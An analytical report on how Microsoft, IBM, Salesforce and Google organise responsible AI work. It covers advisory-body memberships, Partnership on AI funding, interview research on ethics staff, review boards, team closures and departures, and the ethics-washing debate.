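The four companies overlapped on NAIAC more than their responsible AI officers did. Goldman and Montgomery led responsible AI work at their firms, but Microsoft sent Llorens, a research executive, instead of Crampton, and Google's Manyika outranked the people who now present its responsible AI report. The officers themselves have overlapped more on the Partnership's board of directors, where Crampton served first with Rossi and then with King. All three now lead or share the responsible AI role at their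 companies. Goldman never had a seat on the board.

A few people from outside the companies have also served on both bodies. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, was a director of the Partnership and a member of NAIAC. Two other NAIAC members have served on Partnership steering committees: Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, and Trooper Sanders, then head of a non-profit that helps people claim benefits.

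### Working knowledge or influence over the rules

Goldman has described the steering committee on business use as a "community of practice", where companies learn from one another how to govern AI. The best evidence for this comes from the Partnership's guidance on synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has made or altered). Organisations that endorsed the guidance had to publish a case study of how they applied it. Eighteen did so, including Microsoft in 2024 and Google in 2025. Smaller organisations can read these case studies and copy what seems useful. But each organisation wrote about itself, and a case study cannot show whether the organisation would have acted differently without the guidance.

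In 2025 the Partnership examined what 50 of the world's largest companies disclose about their AI and found significant gaps in quality and consistency. It has since issued recommendations on what companies should tell investors.

Critics can also see these memberships as giving a few firms influence over rules that will bind them. The Partnership's funding gives that view some support. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that companies supplied 80% of its income in 2024. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) lists total revenue of just over $9 million for that year, so companies gave about $7.2 million. The corporate share fell to 53% in 2025, which could mean that companies gave less or that foundations gave more. The Partnership says its main corporate funding is never tied to a particular project. That makes it harder for a company to buy a conclusion,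 but the group would still struggle to replace a large donor it had offended.

The Partnership has also moved closer to government since its founders said it would not lobby. In 2024 it held a policy forum in New York with officials from the United Nations and national governments. That year NIST cited its work in three documents, and the Departments of State and Labor also cited it. In 2025 it helped shape the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is the closest link here between the Partnership and binding law, and it covers models like Google's Gemini.

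Beyond Salesforce's single NAIAC seat, members of Goldman's office have served on AI task forces in Washington State and Oregon and on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI. They may well have been the best-informed people on those bodies, but they worked for a company that sells AI agents, as Goldman did when she led NAIAC's group on generative AI.

The evidence shows that the companies had access, but not that they changed any particular rule. NAIAC's support for a voluntary framework suited the industry, but many academics and officials supported it for their own reasons. Salesforce has since published a quick-start guide to the framework for its customers, which it could have done whether or not the industry influenced NAIAC. To judge that influence, an outsider would need to compare what each company asked for with the final text. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that the Partnership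 rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Publishing those names and members' comments on drafts would help outsiders judge influence more than another membership list would.

Access Now complained that the Partnership's conclusions made little difference to what companies did, not that companies dictated those conclusions. This is a problem for the first reading in particular.

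### The White House accord

The US government also seeks commitments from AI companies directly. In 2023, all four companies compared here made voluntary promises on AI safety to the White House. On 29 September 2026, companies signed a newer set of voluntary promises with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

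Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce are not among them.

A seat on NAIAC placed no duty on a member's employer, whereas the accord asks the companies themselves to act by a fixed date and let an outsider check their work. Google is the only one of the four to have made this promise, and also the only one without a single responsible AI officer. It is still unclear how much the audits will achieve. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise may face only embarrassment.

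## What independent research and reporting show about these offices

Companies publish committee charts and case totals but rarely describe what happens when a responsible AI employee and a product manager disagree. Researchers have tried to find out mainly by interviewing these employees. Reporters have talked to people who lost such jobs and sometimes obtained memos and recordings.

### Interviews with ethics staff

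Three interview studies examine ethics work inside companies. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) covers what companies expect of the people they put in charge of ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares how organisations handle this work with how their staff would like them to. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes what happens when ethics staff take their advice to product teams.

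| Study | Interviews | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders with some responsibility for ethics, at companies with over 1,000 employees and offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26, in late 2019 | Staff of 19 organisations, in jobs from engineering to law |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies; four worked in machine learning without an ethics role |

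The researchers kept the employers anonymous, so we can't tell how many interviewees, if any, came from Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce or Google. The studies also have ties to the industry. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote the 2023 study, worked at Google Research. Two of the four people who wrote the 2020 study worked at the Partnership on AI, and Microsoft Research lists the paper by Metcalf and colleagues among its publications. The findings are still unflattering, so these ties probably did not soften them much.

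Metcalf and colleagues found that companies wanted ethics staff to answer outside criticism without challenging the beliefs that had provoked it: that technology can fix social problems, that talented engineers can judge ethical questions well, and that the market rewards the best products. Staff often turned to checklists and software tools because engineers readily accept them, but a team that completes a checklist may think it has finished with ethics. Interviewees were also unsure whether to report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technology officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief lawyer, and the four companies still differ on this.

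Most of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press or regulators. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. In several cases a company created a full-time team only after volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

The researchers also ran a workshop in which 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended a veto that employees, internal committees, investors and directors could all use, and that nobody could overrule. None of the four companies has described a veto that strong.

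### Persuasion without authority

Ali and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why companies can fail to act on good advice, starting with ethics staff's lack of authority. Companies hired ethics staff but seldom let them require changes before a launch, and seldom made early review compulsory. Product managers controlled the time, people and money for fairness tests. Senior leaders set launch dates, partly to impress investors, so ethics staff who needed more time had to ask for it.

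Performance targets made product teams less likely to agree. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, which seldom reflect prevented harms. One intern's job was to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He saw no such proof while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing growth.

Ethics staff relied on persuasion. They found out who had influence in a product team, worked with people who already cared, and presented fairness as a matter of product quality. One staff member rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". Persuasion could work, especially when a team asked for advice early in the design. But the outcome depended heavily on who was on the team, and staff sometimes gave up on teams that resisted. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff had built,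 and one intern had three bosses in three months.

The final step in the argument is that, if a company has no process for stopping a launch, an employee who objects takes a personal risk by opposing the targets that decide promotions. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it. Interviewees said the pressure was often worst for people from marginalised groups, who tended to feel most obliged to speak up.

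The sample may be skewed. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, though others may have been too afraid. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible AI. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This second sample is tiny, but it is useful because product managers are the people ethics staff have to persuade.

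A few interviewees described a more formal system, in which every product had an impact assessment and any "sensitive use" needed a committee's approval. Microsoft also uses the term "sensitive use", but the study does not identify the company they described. Most of those who mentioned such systems liked them. When a review is compulsory, staff no longer have to persuade a team to hold one, though they may still have to persuade it to accept the result.

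### What newer studies add

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that responsible AI work had become more formal since about 2023. More companies had specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and oversight committees, and some included good documentation in employees' performance targets. The 2019 picture of this work as the effort of isolated volunteers is therefore out of date, at least for large companies.

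The conflict with product launches has lasted longer. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff still described small teams, short deadlines and burnout. The figure is an imperfect measure because it counts papers rather than companies, and because researchers who study obstacles tend to find them. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, though the result does not favor their employer.

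Most of the studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants, rather than generative AI. So they are a weak guide to how well Microsoft reviews its many new generative AI products.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes one unnamed technology organisation. Researchers sat in on meetings and interviewed three data scientists and two employees who promoted responsible AI. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but decided that the bigger problem was getting staff to engage with them at all. The researchers caution against generalising from one organisation, but similar disengagement at Microsoft or IBM would be serious because both companies depend on someone close to a project to notice that it is risky.

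### Company case studies and the design of review boards

The World Economic Forum worked with the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University on case studies of Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce. Unlike the interview studies, these name the companies. The companies also cooperated, which gave the writers details that are hard to get from outside. The Salesforce study, for example, explains who sits on the company's advisory council and who makes the final decision.

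That access made the case studies less independent. Two Salesforce employees co-wrote the study of their own company. Employees are also unlikely to use an official case study to describe a product that went ahead over their objections. The case studies are good evidence of the procedures, but not of whether product teams follow them under pressure.

Review boards in other organisations suggest some questions to ask about these offices. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 technical staff from companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them had a review board at work. Three of those boards, including the only one in the technology sector, had no power to make decisions. Four had no settled way to measure success. The two boards in finance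 were stricter. They reviewed every model, looking more closely at riskier ones, and their members served as part of their jobs rather than as volunteers.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices a company has to make when it creates such a board. The table applies them to IBM's Responsible Technology Board.

| Design choice | What IBM has disclosed | What is still unclear |
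|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Reviews projects that focal points send it and sets standards for AI and other new technologies | Which uses need its approval |
| Legal structure | An internal group of IBM employees | Whether management could close it without asking the board of directors |
| Members | Two co-chairs and staff from several departments, including a product manager in 2024 | The full current membership, and whether it includes any outsiders |
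| Decisions | Some uses need its approval | How it votes, and who can overrule it |
| Resources | Little | Its staff and budget |

IBM's board seems able to refuse at least some projects, which puts it ahead of three of the eight boards that Hadley and colleagues studied. Its weakest points are its legal structure and resources. A company can usually close an internal board as easily as it created one, and a board without its own staff has to rely on what project teams tell it.

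Google's external AI ethics council of 2019 lasted little more than a week, which shows how little protection such a body may have. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that the council was due to meet four times that year. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. IBM's board has at least survived since 2019, though its name and chair have both changed.

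### Closures and departures

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI research under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, and dismissed Mitchell the next day. Mitchell had used a script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential files out of the company.

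Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the team saw as an important ally, resigned that April, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Google also promised to double its AI ethics staff, but a year later it would not give Tech Brew (2022) a timetable or figures. Alex Hanna, who had left the team, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that Google was still adding staff and increasing its investment.

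The dispute with Gebru was about a research paper, not a product she had tried to stop, so it is better evidence of how freely Google's researchers could criticise its technology than of how its launch reviews worked. But a reviewer who has watched a colleague leave after a dispute with management may be slower to object in a launch review. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed at various companies cited Gebru's case as proof of the risks.

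Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, a group of engineers, designers and philosophers, helped product teams apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft replied that the Office of Responsible AI remained, and that over six years the company had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

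Microsoft kept its central office, but that only partly answers the employees' complaint that product teams often did not understand how the rules applied to them. The Ethics and Society team had explained this to them. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, had told the team in October that Microsoft was moving this work into the product groups. The move could have brought the advice closer to the engineers, or left the advisers reporting to people with launch dates to meet.

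Platformer also obtained a recording of that meeting, in which Montgomery says that pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly is "very very high". Anonymous interviewees had described this launch pressure, and Montgomery names the executives it came from. Scott now helps lead Microsoft's Responsible AI Council. An executive who wants to release products quickly can still chair a careful review, but will sometimes have to decide against their own deadline.

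Google's Responsible Innovation team checked projects against the company's AI Principles and did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. Its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left her role in January 2024, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wired report. Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

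This was more a reorganisation than a closure. It is consistent with Google's current arrangement, in which a Trust and Safety executive helps present the annual responsible AI report. But Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations can damage ethics work even when nobody loses a job, because staff lose the contacts they need to influence products.

Later changes drew less attention. Microsoft put its central responsible AI office inside a larger group in 2025, and Christina Montgomery left IBM for General Motors. The most prominent stories still concern Google and Microsoft, but that does not show that IBM and Salesforce treat their staff better, since reporters may watch those two companies less closely.

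### The charge of ethics washing

"Ethics washing" means doing ethics work for show. Critics argue that principles, committees and senior titles cost a large company little, improve its reputation and help it argue that it does not need regulation. Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people at Silicon Valley events describe ethics as self-regulation that would keep government away. One engineer told them that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) uses Google as its example and argues that problems begin when researchers' findings threaten profits.

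A company can also have sincere staff and busy committees without changing much. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and compare it with how employers responded to American anti-discrimination law. Research on that law found that employers had set up personnel procedures that could become detached from how they treated people. Legal scholars have found that courts may accept such procedures as evidence of care even when nothing else has changed. If regulators treat AI reviews the same way, a company could get legal protection from reviews that rarely change its products.

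Ali and colleagues give the best answer to simple accusations of ethics washing. They agree that companies' policies and practice often diverge, but they consider the accusations too crude because ethics staff do get some of their recommendations adopted, even if inconsistently. Some restrictions also cost companies business. Microsoft refused to sell facial recognition to a police customer, and Salesforce risked losing retailers that sold assault weapons.

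This answer is a better defense of the employees than of their employers. If a product improves only because one employee is unusually persuasive, the company deserves limited credit for its system. But critics put too much weight on motive. A review can stop a harmful product even if the company set it up to protect its reputation, and sincerity doesn't guarantee that a review will be useful. A more informative measure is how often a review delays, changes or cancels something the company wanted to sell.

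### Whether advice changed a product

The closest thing to a test is Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the Ethics and Society team warned in a memo that users could closely imitate an artist's work by typing little more than the artist's name. The team suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo.

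Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have chosen a different remedy. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to see the tool before and after the memo, and a record of who ordered the changes and why. Even with that evidence, it would still be possible that the engineers would have made the same changes without the memo.

Successful objections are even harder to find. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Reporters are more likely to hear from employees whose advice failed, while a company that cooperates with a case study can steer writers towards advice that worked. Anonymous interviews avoid some of this bias, but readers cannot connect them to a particular product. Only two of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed used controlled experiments. Interviews and press reports both indicate that launch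 pressure weakens ethics work, but neither can show what a company would have released without its responsible AI office.

One health-sector board in the study by Hadley and colleagues counts the problems it catches before an algorithm goes into use. The same count from Microsoft would be more informative than its case totals.
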